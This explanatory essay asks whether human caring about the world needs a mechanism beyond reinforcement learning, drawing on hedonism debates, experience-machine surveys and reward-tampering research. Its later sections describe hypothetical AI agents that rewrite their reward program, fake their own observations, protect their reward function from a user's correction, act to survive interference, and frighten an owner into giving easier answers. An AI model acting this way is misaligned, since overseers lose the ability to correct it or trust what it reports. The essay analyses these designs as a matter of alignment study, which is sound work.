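# Whether human caring about the world requires a special mechanism beyond general reinforcement learning

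## What is being asked, and what would count as a special mechanism?

Human beings care about things outside themselves. A parent wants her child to be safe even when she will have no way of finding out. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a general theory of how an animal or a machine comes to want anything. According to this theory, the learner changes its behaviour to get more of a numerical signal called reward. On a naive reading, this implies that a parent wants the signal itself, and would be as content with a drug that produced it as with a safe child. Many people say they would refuse such a drug. Researchers therefore disagree about whether human caring follows from RL or needs a special mechanism that nobody has yet identified.

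"Caring about the world" here means preferring one state of the world to another even when one's own future experience would be the same in both. For example, a person might have to choose between two buttons. Each makes a rabbit disappear and gives the person a pill that erases the memory of it, but one makes the rabbit disappear painfully. The person will feel the same afterwards either way, so someone who still prefers the painless button cares about the rabbit.

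That example comes from a 2025 discussion under Steven Byrnes's *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was criticising a plan by two pioneers of RL, David Silver and Richard Sutton, for giving goals to future AI agents. A commenter asked how people turn down rewards that a reward-driven machine would presumably take, and after several rounds the commenter and Byrnes had narrowed their disagreement to the example of cocaine. The commenter argued that people do not want to take cocaine, so RL within a human lifetime cannot be the full explanation, while Byrnes argued that the human brain does run on RL, so RL does not imply wanting cocaine.

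Three claims are in play, and they cannot all be true:

- RL within a lifetime accounts for what people want.
- An agent that RL has shaped will want to go straight to the source of its reward, once it is clever enough to know where the source is.
- Plenty of people know what cocaine does and do not want it.

Byrnes and the commenter both accept the claim about cocaine. The commenter also accepts the claim about clever agents and rejects the claim that RL accounts for human wants, while Byrnes does the reverse. Neither can persuade the other by citing people who refuse drugs, because both arguments start from the fact that such people exist.

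Cocaine is also a slightly imperfect example. Its users lose money, health and friends, so an agent that wanted only reward over a long life might refuse it. The dispute is about a drug without these harms, which would give its user only the feeling.

### Reinforcement learning, by way of a stubbed toe

When a woman stubs her toe on a chair, her brain produces a sharply negative reward signal. The reward signal is the number, or the equivalent brain activity, that drives learning at that moment. The reward function is the rule or circuit that produces the signal. Hers makes a stubbed toe bad and makes food good when she is hungry. She never had to learn that pain is bad, because her genome fixed that part of the reward function. Researchers call such a part an innate drive or a primary reward.

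The next night she feels reluctant as she nears the same spot, before anything has touched her. The reluctance comes from her value function, a learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is. Textbooks define the value of a situation *s* as the total reward that the learner can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the future fades. The learner does not know this total and has to estimate it from experience. In the most common method, temporal-difference learning, it corrects its estimate after each step:

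new V(s) = old V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − old V(s)]

The part in square brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between what the learner got and what it expected. What it got includes V(s′), the estimated value of its new situation, which is how a bad event at the chair can lower the estimated value of the doorway that leads to it. The number α sets how far each error moves the estimate. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an earlier post by Byrnes, describes an agent that rates a scenario at 10 points but gets a reward signal of −5 when it happens. If nothing of value follows, the error is −15. With α at 0.2, the estimate drops by 3 points, to 7. If the same thing keeps happening, the estimate approaches −5, the errors shrink to nothing, and learning about that scenario stops.

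An error shows that something went worse than expected, but not what to blame. If someone bumps into a chair in the dark while fetching a glass of water, the blame could fall on the chair, the darkness or the water. Credit assignment is the process that determines which thoughts, events or actions gain or lose value after a reward, and much of the later argument depends on how it works.

In the afternoon the woman moves the chair, though she has never been rewarded for moving it. She knows that chairs stay where people put them and that she will walk that way again tonight, so she can picture both outcomes and pick the one her value function rates higher. This is model-based RL, in which the agent learns a model of the world and uses it to judge plans before acting. A model-free learner has no such model, so it would have to stub its toe a few more times before it formed the habit of veering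 left.

A planner cannot query its own reward function about hypothetical outcomes, a limit that Byrnes stresses in an earlier post and that matters a great deal for the cocaine dispute. It can only observe the reward for what actually happens. For example, someone may expect to dislike a film the second time and find that she likes it better. When she evaluates a plan, she therefore relies on a learned estimate of the reward, which can be wrong. This is why Byrnes thinks an untried drug need not attract anyone.

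Textbook RL describes brains only roughly, and Byrnes doubts that anything in biology computes the discounted sum in the first formula. In his account, an idea comes to mind and seems good or bad, and the person acts on it if it seems good enough. This account still has roles for a reward function and a value function.

Natural selection works over many generations. Animals that did not mind injury left fewer descendants, so the genome came to build brains in which injury produces negative reward. Selection changes the reward function and the learning procedure, while learning within one life changes the value function. Byrnes attributes the brain's learning algorithms and reward functions to evolution, and in the 2025 thread he adds behaviour that bypasses the main RL system, such as the vomiting reflex. His opponent in that thread describes evolution as a kind of RL that continues after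 the individual creature dies. The comparison has some merit, but "RL" in "RL explains caring" could then refer to evolution or to learning within a lifetime. From here on, "RL" without qualification means learning within a lifetime.

### Wanting the reward itself

Wireheading means stimulating or altering one's own reward system directly instead of bringing about what normally triggers it. For example, a pill that abolished pain would stop the woman's toe from hurting but leave it just as bruised. Taking cocaine is a familiar approximation of wireheading. Byrnes classes doing crosswords as a way of "reward hacking" the human drive to resolve confusion, but this differs from wireheading. Although someone created the confusion for the solver to resolve, she does resolve it, and that triggers her reward in the usual way.

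The expectation that clever RL agents will pursue the reward signal itself has serious defenders, at least for artificial agents. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* introduces the argument of a paper Cohen co-wrote, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Rewards*. The argument is that training can leave the ultimate source of reward ambiguous, and that an agent may then hijack the immediate source rather than pursue the one its designers had in mind. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, extends the worry to any sufficiently powerful RL system that meets a handful of assumptions. If the argument holds for every capable learner, and people are capable learners of this type, then people who turn down wireheading must have something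 it leaves out. But their refusal is not puzzling if the argument depends on assumptions that brains do not meet.

How much there is to explain depends on what "wanting reward" means. Byrnes's earlier post distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where an agent wants more reward, other things equal, from a strong one, where it wants more reward and cares about nothing else. A weak drive in this sense can still be powerful, as long as the agent also cares about other things. A smoker who cannot resist the next cigarette but also loves his family has at most a weak drive. Byrnes thinks almost all people have the weak drive but not the strong one, though he cautions that feelings of pleasure may not correspond neatly to the brain's actual reward signal.

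This distinction makes the cocaine example less striking. People who refuse the drug lack a strong drive, but they may well have a weak one that other concerns outweighed. A special mechanism is necessary only if RL alone would give an intelligent learner the strong drive, or would at least make the weak one outweigh other concerns far more often than it does in people.

### Four things "special mechanism" might mean

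A "special mechanism" could mean a learning algorithm other than RL. Another participant in the 2025 thread proposed something close to this, using the example of a captured revolutionary who lets his torturers kill him rather than reveal a secret. The participant suggested that evolution hard-wired part of human motivation to work somewhat like a utility maximiser, a system that scores states or histories of the world and acts to get the best score. In this account, experience helps to set the scores, but sometimes they lock, and later rewards can barely shift them. Byrnes prefers a simpler explanation, in which the prisoner weighs pain against the drive to feel liked and admired and does whatever is more motivating. He knew of no case in which evolution had adjusted the brain's wiring or learning rules in detail to prevent reward hacking. But it is hard to say how much an algorithm must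 differ from RL to count as something else. Byrnes describes the brain's algorithm as a variation on model-based RL that nobody has invented yet, and anyone who takes "RL" to mean the algorithms now in textbooks could fairly call that a special mechanism.

The special mechanism could also be an unusual reward function paired with an ordinary learning algorithm. According to Byrnes, the human reward function makes suffocation and pain bad and eating when hungry good, and it also contains social drives. Silver and Sutton had suggested that an AI fitness assistant could take its reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. Byrnes expects that a powerful agent with rewards of that type would not care whether its users lived or died. He suspects that people differ from such an agent because they have "non-behaviorist" reward, his term for reward that depends on what the agent is thinking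 and not only on its outward behaviour and the results. He says that nobody, himself included, knows how the brain produces this kind of reward. Byrnes therefore believes that kindness requires a special ingredient, but he doesn't think that wanting real things in general does, because a learner tends by default to want the conspicuous things in the world that came just before its past rewards.

A third possibility is that the goals come from outside the individual's learning. The commenter who raised cocaine holds that people mostly carry out strategies that evolution has learned and, on top of those, the strategies of their culture, with very little personal learning added. Caring about the world then has to come from inheritance or imitation. Whether this counts as special innate content depends on how complete the inherited goal is. Byrnes agrees that fear of heights is innate, and thinks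 that RL then turns it into flexible, intelligent ways of avoiding cliffs; the commenter thinks that much more of the final goal is inherited ready-made. They also disagree about culture. Byrnes grants that people copy one another constantly, but says they do it because they want to. A person becomes more likely to try skateboarding when someone she admires takes it up, and less likely when someone she despises does.

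Finally, caring might involve a layer of commitment or endorsement on top of desire. Byrnes's earlier post describes a man who prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and is untroubled by the thought that his taste may one day reverse, but who would be appalled to learthat his brain was going to make him gradually stop loving his children. Byrnes treats the second reaction as one more desire, about the man's own future desires. Someone else could hold that endorsing a desire differs in kind from having it, so that a creature with many strong desires about the world might still not care about anything. On that view, even a complete theory of reward would not settle whether caring requires a special mechanism.

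Under these different meanings, two people can agree about every fact of a case and still disagree about whether it involves a special mechanism. Take a mother who refuses a pill that would make her feel, falsely, that her daughter was thriving. Suppose both observers accept that natural selection gave her reward function a part that responds to her child, that ordinary RL then led her to value this particular girl enormously, and that she would hate to lose the attachment. The first observer says that she needs no special mechanism, because she learned to care through the same algorithm that got the chair moved. This observer is comparing her with a creature that has a different learning procedure. The second says that she obviously has a special mechanism, because the algorithm would not have produced the attachment without the innate part of her reward function. The comparison here is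 with a learner that has the same procedure but more generic rewards.

Clarifying the terms settles only part of the dispute between Byrnes and the commenter. They also make different predictions about a learner that grows more intelligent and begins to understand its own reward system. The commenter expects it to want the reward signal itself more and more as its understanding improves. Byrnes agrees that an agent that has tried wireheading will want more of it, but denies that understanding alone would lead it to try. The commenter would therefore advise engineers to do much of the learning outside the agent and give it the results, as evolution did with people. Byrnes would have them keep looking for a reward function that makes an agent care about human beings. He thinks one probably exists but says nobody has found it.

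## Do people care about the world, or only about their experience of it?

Psychological hedonism is the theory that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. On this view, a mother wants her child to be safe only because a safe child brings her joy and an injured one would bring her misery. If the theory is true, nobody cares about the world in the sense defined above, so there is no need to explain how RL could produce such caring. People would be seeking something close to their own reward signal, and children and friends would just be ways of getting it.

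The name "hedonism" often also refers to a theory of well-being, which holds that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. Psychological hedonism is a theory of what motivates people, and a person could want things that do her no good. Philosophers designed most of the surveys described below to test the theory of well-being, so the answers are only indirect evidence about motives.

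Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, raised the classic objection to psychological hedonism in 1726, in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons*. Butler thought people get pleasure from eating food, but not from swallowing a stone, because they already have an appetite for food and the pleasure comes from satisfying it. In the same way, a football supporter is delighted when her team wins because she wanted it to win. If Butler is right, someone who desired only pleasure would get very little of it, just as a spectator who wanted only the delight, and didn't care who won, would be unmoved by the result.

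Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, a philosopher and a biologist, answer Butler in *Unto Others* (1998). Suppose a man wants pleasure and believes food will give him some, so he wants food, eats it and enjoys it. His desire for food comes before his enjoyment, as Butler says it must, yet he wants the food only as a means to pleasure. So even if pleasures depend on desires for other things, it does not follow that anyone wants those things for their own sake. Sober and Wilson also doubt that every pleasure needs a prior desire, since people can enjoy the smell of violets without having wanted to smell anything.

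This reply shows that Butler's argument does not disprove hedonism, but it leaves open whether hedonism is true. A desire that began as a means to pleasure may persist after it stops bringing pleasure, and the supporter may go on wanting her team to win through twenty mostly miserable seasons. We can find out whether people want something for itself or for the pleasure it brings only by offering them the pleasure alone.

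### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate a customer's brain so that she would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while she was really floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. If she ran short of ideas, she could choose from experiences that businesses had collected by researching other people's lives. Nozick asked whether she should plug in for life.

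Nozick later rewrote the story to remove some easy reasons for refusing. In the 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Everyone else can have one too, so nobody needs to stay behind to help others. People who enter forget that they did, so the knowledge cannot spoil their pleasure.

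Anyone who still refuses is giving up a great deal of pleasure, apparently because they want to actually write the novel and have the friend. In a 2000 paper discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Silverstein argued that even this preference comes from pleasure, because pleasure determines how people form all their desires. But that is a claim about where desires come from. Someone who learned to want real friends because friendship was pleasant may now want the friends themselves, and would then turn down imitations. Byrnes could accept most of Silverstein's claim, with "reward" in place of "pleasure", and still deny that people want the reward.

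Dan Weijers put Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students in marketing and philosophy classes. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he reports that 66 of them, about 84%, preferred reality. About a third of those 66 gave reasons the scenario rules out, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, or that it would be depressing to come out every two years to choose new experiences, as the 1974 version requires. Even without the third who ignored the scenario's terms, most of the class preferred reality.

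In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking respondents to imagine that they were already connected to the machine. A man comes to their door and tells them that their whole life so far has been a computer program. According to the 2022 blog post *a response to experience machine*, the machine's operators had meant to connect someone else. They apologise and offer a choice between going back to real life and staying connected with the memory of the conversation removed.

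The respondents were undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy, 24 for each version of the story. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results:

- When the story gave no details of their real life, 54% chose to return to it.
- When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 13% did.
- When real life meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13% as the share of people who choose reality when they are already in a machine, but it doesn't mention the prison.

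In the Monaco version, half of the students chose to stay in the machine, which neither hedonism nor valuing reality easily explains. A hedonist should leave for a millionaire's life, assuming it would be more enjoyable, and so should anyone who values reality. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether real or virtual, and turn down Nozick's machine for the same reason. He also tried a version in which the man adds that real life is nothing like the life they have experienced so far, and 59% preferred to stay. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still favours this explanation and suggests that risk aversion may contribute.

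### How much status quo bias explains

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Comparing the two groups of students gives a rough measure of its effect. Of Weijers's students, 84% would not leave reality for the machine, while only 54% of De Brigard's would leave the machine for a real life they knew nothing about. But these were different students answering differently worded questions, and in a group of 24, one student shifts the result by four percentage points.

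Weijers tried to isolate the bias by changing Nozick's scenario in steps. In his final version, a stranger learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now settle in one or the other, and respondents say which would be best for him, ignoring any effects on his family and friends. About 55% of roughly 80 students chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's original scenario.

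*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) splits this 40-point difference into three parts. Tidying up irrelevant features of the story accounted for 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and giving the stranger a half-and-half history for another 12. Only the last step was aimed purely at the status quo, which suggests that status quo bias explains less than a third of the change. Its share may be larger, since people choosing for a stranger have no familiar life of their own to lose. Weijers guessed about 25%, with a question mark on each side of the figure.

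Status quo bias also fits poorly with psychological hedonism. A student who stays in the machine when Monaco would be more pleasant gives up pleasure to keep the life she knows. Her choice may be irrational, but she is not pursuing pleasure alone. The hedonist can reply that the upheaval would be so unpleasant that staying is more comfortable. The upheaval might cause a few bad weeks, but it is harder to believe that it would outweigh a lifetime of luxury.

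The people who answered about Boris may value both pleasure and reality, and may think that his machine offers enough pleasure to make up for losing reality. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) therefore made the two lives equally happy. In either life, Boris will live just as long, forget having chosen, and believe that he is in reality. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that he should choose the real life. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

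The form had no option for people who thought the two lives equally good, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a mistake serious enough to undermine the study. But Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself. A better objection is that Boris loses no pleasure by choosing reality, so even someone who was almost sure that only pleasure counts would have a reason to choose it, in case reality matters too.

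That objection has force in a debate about well-being, where philosophers want to know how much reality is worth. It has much less force here, because caring about the world only requires preferring one outcome to another when one's own future experience would be the same either way. Rowland's result is limited because his respondents said what would be good for an imaginary man, with nothing at stake for themselves, and people do not always want for themselves what they recommend to others. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* notes that some people who refuse the machine would advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

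Much of people's attachment to reality seems to be attachment to other people. In a survey that Weijers presented in 2018, 42% of 140 American respondents said they should accept a permanent place in a machine that supplied enhanced versions of their favourite people. In a version given to another 101 people, all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be permanently out of reach, and 68% said they should accept. The machine offered the same imitations in both versions, so many who refused in the first version probably wanted to keep the real people. But a hedonist can also explain the change, since a world without friends or family would be lonelier.

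Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill that greatly improves how people feel but does not affect how they perceive the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of their respondents favoured the machine and 53% favoured the pill. Someone who takes the pill keeps her real friends and her real job, and gives up only the match between her feelings and her circumstances. The encyclopedia therefore treats the pill as a different thought experiment, about whether feelings should suit the situation.

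The pill may be a more useful test than Nozick's tank for the argument between Byrnes and the commenter, because it is much more like cocaine, which both men assumed people do not want. About half of survey respondents accept something similar to cocaine when it lacks the drug's reputation. Many people will apparently take extra pleasure directly as long as they can keep the rest of their lives, as one would expect if they had a weak wireheading drive but not a strong one.

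### A copied blanket and a stranger in pain

All of these surveys ask for opinions about imaginary situations. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom instead gave young children a choice that the children believed was real. They showed the children a scientific-looking machine that could supposedly copy any object. The machine was a magician's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped a matching item into it.

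Some of the children slept every night with an attachment object, such as a blanket or soft toy. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* reports that a quarter of these children refused to let the machine copy it. Most of the others allowed the copying but then wanted the original back. *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (Hood and Bloom, 2008) reports that children were more willing to accept an identical replacement for a toy that was merely a favourite. In a second study, children often valued an object that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an exact copy, but they showed no such preference with another kind of valuable object.

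The children wanted the particular blanket that had been in their bed all along, even though, as far as they knew, the copy looked and felt the same. This counts against a crude hedonism in which a child wants whatever produces the familiar sensations. A more careful hedonist will point out that the child knows which blanket is the copy, and that knowing this could stop it from comforting her. She would then be choosing the original to protect her future comfort. Hood and Bloom's experiment cannot rule this out, because no child could choose to take the copy and forget the exchange.

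Concern for other people raises the same difficulty. Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, so a person who helps may only be trying to make herself feel better. The psychologist Daniel Batson designed a series of experiments to separate this motive from concern for the sufferer. *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, which he and his colleagues published in 1981, describes one of the best known. In it, 44 female students watched a videotape of an actress, believing it was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. After two of the ten planned rounds, Elaine was plainly distressed, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

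Batson's team varied how easily the observer could get away. Half of the women had agreed to watch only two rounds, so they could say no and leave. The other half would have to watch all ten if they refused to help. The team also varied how much the observer was likely to sympathise with Elaine, by showing her a questionnaire in which Elaine's interests and values were either very like her own or very unlike them. With 11 women in each group, these were the shares who offered to take the shocks:

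| | Could leave after two rounds | Had to watch all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the observer | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the observer | 91% | 82% |

Most observers who had little in common with Elaine helped her when the alternative was to keep watching, but few did when they could leave, as a hedonist would expect. Observers who resembled her helped at a high rate whether or not they could leave. Sympathy of this kind therefore does not seem to work only by making people want to escape an upsetting sight.

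But a person cannot escape some feelings by leaving the room. An observer who sympathised with Elaine may have expected to feel guilty all evening if she walked out, or to go on picturing the shocks. She may also have looked forward to the pleasure of having helped. Batson later tested several such explanations, but Sober and Wilson conclude in *Unto Others* that the psychological experiments do not refute hedonism. Each time an experimenter removes one expected feeling, the hedonist can suggest another.

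### Pills for a mathematician and buttons for a rabbit

A commenter on *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* pointed out that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that made her feel she had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. People are a product of ordinary learning, so some combination of learning methods must be able to produce that refusal. Byrnes asked in reply what her reward function contains, since it cannot contain the Riemann hypothesis. He guessed that her ambition comes from two innate drives, to resolve confusion and to feel liked and admired. He then considered several variations of the offer.

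Suppose first that the pill will lead her to figure out something that feels important and to enjoy the admiration of people who matter to her, but not to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes thinks she will accept, because she will assume she is going to solve some other important problem. If the pill gives her only a false memory of the proof, he expects her to refuse, because she would not figure anything out or win any admiration. If it gives her an equally good feeling without the discovery or the admiration, he expects her to compare it to cocaine and refuse. Finally, if someone offered to tell her the proof secretly and let her take the credit, Byrnes expects that some people in her position would agree. He thinks others would refuse, because human social drives respond to what a person is thinking, and many people get no satisfaction from admiration they know they got by fraud.

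Byrnes has no survey to support these predictions. His explanation of the false memory is the least convincing. A woman who sincerely remembered proving the Riemann hypothesis would surely be proud of it, at least until she looked for her proof and could not find it. That pride is a future pleasure, which ought to tempt a hedonist. To explain why she is not tempted, one has to suppose that she judges the offer by what she knows now, that the memory would be false, and not by how she would feel later.

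Refusing the offer that resembles cocaine is easier to reconcile with psychological hedonism. Byrnes explains that a person's reward function would rate an addictive drug as good once she had taken it, but her value function, which evaluates the plan in advance, rates it as bad. He adds that some people even take medicines that change what their own reward function responds to. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. All of this is compatible with hedonism, since an intelligent hedonist would also refuse a drug that was going to make her miserable in the long run.

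The person in the earlier example who has to make a rabbit disappear cannot reason in this way, because the pill will erase her memory whichever button she presses. She will have no guilt to avoid tomorrow, so a preference for the painless button cannot come from predicting how she will feel. Most readers can tell from their own reaction that people have this preference, so no survey is needed to show it, although how much they would pay to spare the rabbit is a separate question.

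In discussing Nozick's machine, Sober and Wilson describe a form of hedonism that can explain even this. They suggest that people refuse to plug in because the idea of life in the machine is painful to them when they consider it, even though the life itself would be pleasant. In the same way, the person at the buttons finds it unpleasant to imagine the rabbit in pain and chooses the option that is easier to think about. Since people usually feel better about the option they choose, this form of hedonism can explain every result so far, including the answers about Boris and the children's loyalty to their blankets.

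But this is probably no longer a theory on which people care only about their own experience. The unpleasant feeling explains why the person avoids the painful button, but the feeling is a response to what would happen to the rabbit. If she only wanted to get rid of the feeling, she would welcome a drug that made her indifferent to rabbits for the next minute, since she could then press either button in comfort. Most people who cared about the rabbit would refuse the drug. The hedonist can reply that the thought of taking the drug is also unpleasant, and can give the same answer to any similar example. However, he is then describing someone who consistently acts to protect the rabbit, even when there is an easier way to spare her own feelings.

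Hedonism can therefore explain most of the experiments by appealing to guilt, loneliness or the discomfort of change, which people can foresee and try to avoid. It can explain the rabbit example only if people choose by how the thought of an outcome feels now, rather than by how the outcome will feel. On that reading, people do care about the world in the sense defined above. This fits Byrnes's account of choice, in which people act on ideas that seem good enough. His reply to the rabbit example treats predicting one's own future feelings as optional. For example, a woman is attracted to the idea of going to the candy store because it brings eating candy to mind, and eating candy has often come just before a reward. She doesn't need to work out how happy the candy will make her.

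## When does a reinforcement learner pursue its own reward signal?

Someone who refuses a pill that would make her stop caring about rabbits is judging the future by what she cares about now rather than by how content she would be after taking it. The designer of an artificial agent can choose either way of judging by changing a subscript in the agent's objective.

Take an agent that is making a plan at time 0 and has a model of the world good enough to predict where each plan would lead. An agent that wants as much reward signal as possible picks the plan with the highest value of

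E[R₁(s₁) + γR₂(s₂) + γ²R₃(s₃) + …]

Here s₁ is the state of the world one step from now, s₂ the state one step later, and so on. R₁ is the reward function that will be operating at step 1, so R₁(s₁) is the signal the agent will actually receive then. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

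The reward functions need subscripts because a reward function is a physical thing, such as a program on a computer or a circuit in a brain, and the agent's actions may change it. An agent can instead score every future state with the function it has at time 0:

E[R₀(s₁) + γR₀(s₂) + γ²R₀(s₃) + …]

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares the same two objectives, but sums rewards over a fixed number of steps without discounting. An agent with the R₁, R₂, R₃ objective is a signal maximiser, and one that uses R₀ throughout is a current-function agent.

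Suppose a household robot can either make tea or alter the program that calculates its reward. Its current reward function gives 1 if someone has a cup of tea and 0 otherwise. If the robot altered the program, nobody would have tea, but the program would send a reward signal of 10.

| | Signal the robot will receive | Score under its present function |
|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 1 | 1 |
| Alter the program | 10 | 0 |

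A signal maximiser alters the program because tampering would produce a signal of 10, while making tea would produce 1. A current-function agent makes the tea because its current reward function assigns 0 to tampering and 1 to tea. Both robots know that tampering would produce a signal of 10, so the second does not choose tea out of ignorance, and more intelligence would not change its choice. The commenter who argued with Byrnes expected a clever learner to want its reward signal more as it came to understand it. This is true of signal maximisers but not of current-function agents. Everitt and colleagues treat both as designs for RL agents, so RL by itself does not imply pursuit of the signal.

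Even a signal maximiser may go on making tea if tampering takes long enough. Suppose the robot must work for *n* steps without reward to tamper with its signal, and then receives a reward of 10 at every step forever, while making tea gives a reward of 1 at every step. Tampering is better when 10γⁿ is greater than 1. With γ at 0.9, the robot will work for up to 21 steps to tamper, but with γ at 0.5 it will work for at most three. Impatience cannot explain why people refuse a pleasure pill, though, because a pill works quickly, so impatience should make it more tempting, if anything.

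### The delusion box

The robot's reward in this example depends on whether someone really has tea. A real robot would have to judge that from a camera image, which it might be able to tamper with. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out how four kinds of agent would behave if they could control their own inputs.

They modelled their agents on AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable world consistent with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the best expected result. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The box runs any program the agent writes and can change the agent's observations before the agent receives them. At first it lets everything through unchanged.

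The RL agent receives its reward as a number between 0 and 1 within its observations, so it can program the box to show 1 forever. It has to be fairly sure that the box exists before it tries. If *p* is the probability that the box exists, using it is worth at least *p* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), where r̄ is the average reward the agent would get by leaving the box alone if it exists, and a world without a box is assumed to give full reward at every step. The agent will therefore use the box by the time *p* passes 1/(2 − r̄), which is 67% if r̄ is 0.5 and 91% if r̄ is 0.9. A higher average reward delays the agent's use of the box but prevents it only if that average is 1.

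Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent receives no reward from outside. It scores a success when its observations pass a test for its own goal, and quicker successes count for more. It uses the box to fake these observations whenever that takes fewer steps than achieving the goal. If its goal were to see a full cup of tea, it would show itself a picture of one. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns a point for each correct prediction, uses the box to feed itself something predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which scores by ruling out possible worlds, has a reason to leave the box alone most of the time, since it learns nothing about the world from a program it wrote itself.

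Of the four agents, the goal-seeking agent is the most instructive for the dispute about human caring, because it deludes itself even though it pursues something other than reward. It does this because its goal is about its observations. Replacing the reward signal with some other score is therefore not enough to make an agent care about the world, since that requires a goal that refers to the world.

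Ring and Orseau compare these agents to people on drugs. The RL agent fits the comparison poorly, because it alters only its reward and still sees everything else clearly. They find goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents closer to the human case, because those agents have to blind themselves to the world. The RL agent also has good reason to stay alert, since once its reward is at the maximum, all it has left to do is prevent anyone from interfering. When Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code, they found that in a simplified case the best RL agent with a delusion box would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim was to survive.

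Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, suggested an observation-utility maximiser, an agent that calculates its own utility from its entire history of actions and observations instead of receiving a reward. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* describes a similar change to AIXI, which would otherwise hack its input channel to observe only good things. Because the history includes the agent's own actions, the utility function could assign zero utility to any history in which the agent reprogrammed its box. The goal-seeking agent's test lacks this safeguard because it depends only on observations.

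Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function that depends on the whole history can always prevent this kind of cheating, provided that some fixed policy reliably does the job. The function rewards the agent for as long as it follows that policy. But a designer who could write this function could program the behaviour directly and would not need a learner, so the result shows that a solution exists but doesn't help anyone find a useful one.

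Dewey also described an agent that is unsure what to value. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, it assigns probabilities to many utility functions and updates those probabilities as it acts. It scores each possible future by what it would then believe about value. This can go wrong if the agent can influence what it learns. Suppose the tea robot does not know whether its owner wants tea or water, and water is less work. If it believes whatever she says, it may score higher by frightening her into saying "water". To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues propose a learning process whose expected result does not depend on what the agent does. A robot that understood that frightened people give unreliable answers would learn nothing from an answer given under threat, so it would have no reason to threaten her.

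### Keeping the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues trace current-function agents to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. They call the principle current-RF (reward function) optimisation and illustrate it with a grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change what the function rewards by stepping on certain tiles.

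The best plan depends on the objective and on what the agent assumes about its own later choices:

| Agent | How it treats its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Signal maximiser | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current-function agent that expects to obey its later reward function later on | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Current-function agent that plans as if it would always obey its present function | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles | Diamonds |

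The agent that collects only rocks has no incentive to inflate its reward, but it does have one to protect its reward function, even from a correction, because it foresees that it would stop collecting rocks if it came to want diamonds. The father in Byrnes's example, who would be appalled to learn that he was going to stop loving his children, is in a similar position. The alcoholic who takes disulfiram is also protecting his current goals, but he does it by changing what his reward system responds to, so that he will act tomorrow on what he wants today. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that familiar learning algorithms may already differ in whether they take such later changes into account. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, may do so, while Q-learning, which assumes that the best action will follow, may ignore them.

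These results also require the reward function to stay private. If other agents can inspect it, an agent may alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. For an agent that foresees its own later choices, the results also require that changes to the reward function reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent may make a change just to see how the user reacts.

The most important assumption for humans is that the present reward function scores states of the world and gives no credit for later having a reward function that assigns higher rewards. Without this assumption, wireheading is a problem again. A person who already values being high will judge a drug by her present values and take it. Judging by present values therefore protects people from wireheading only if they don't already value it or if they value other things more.

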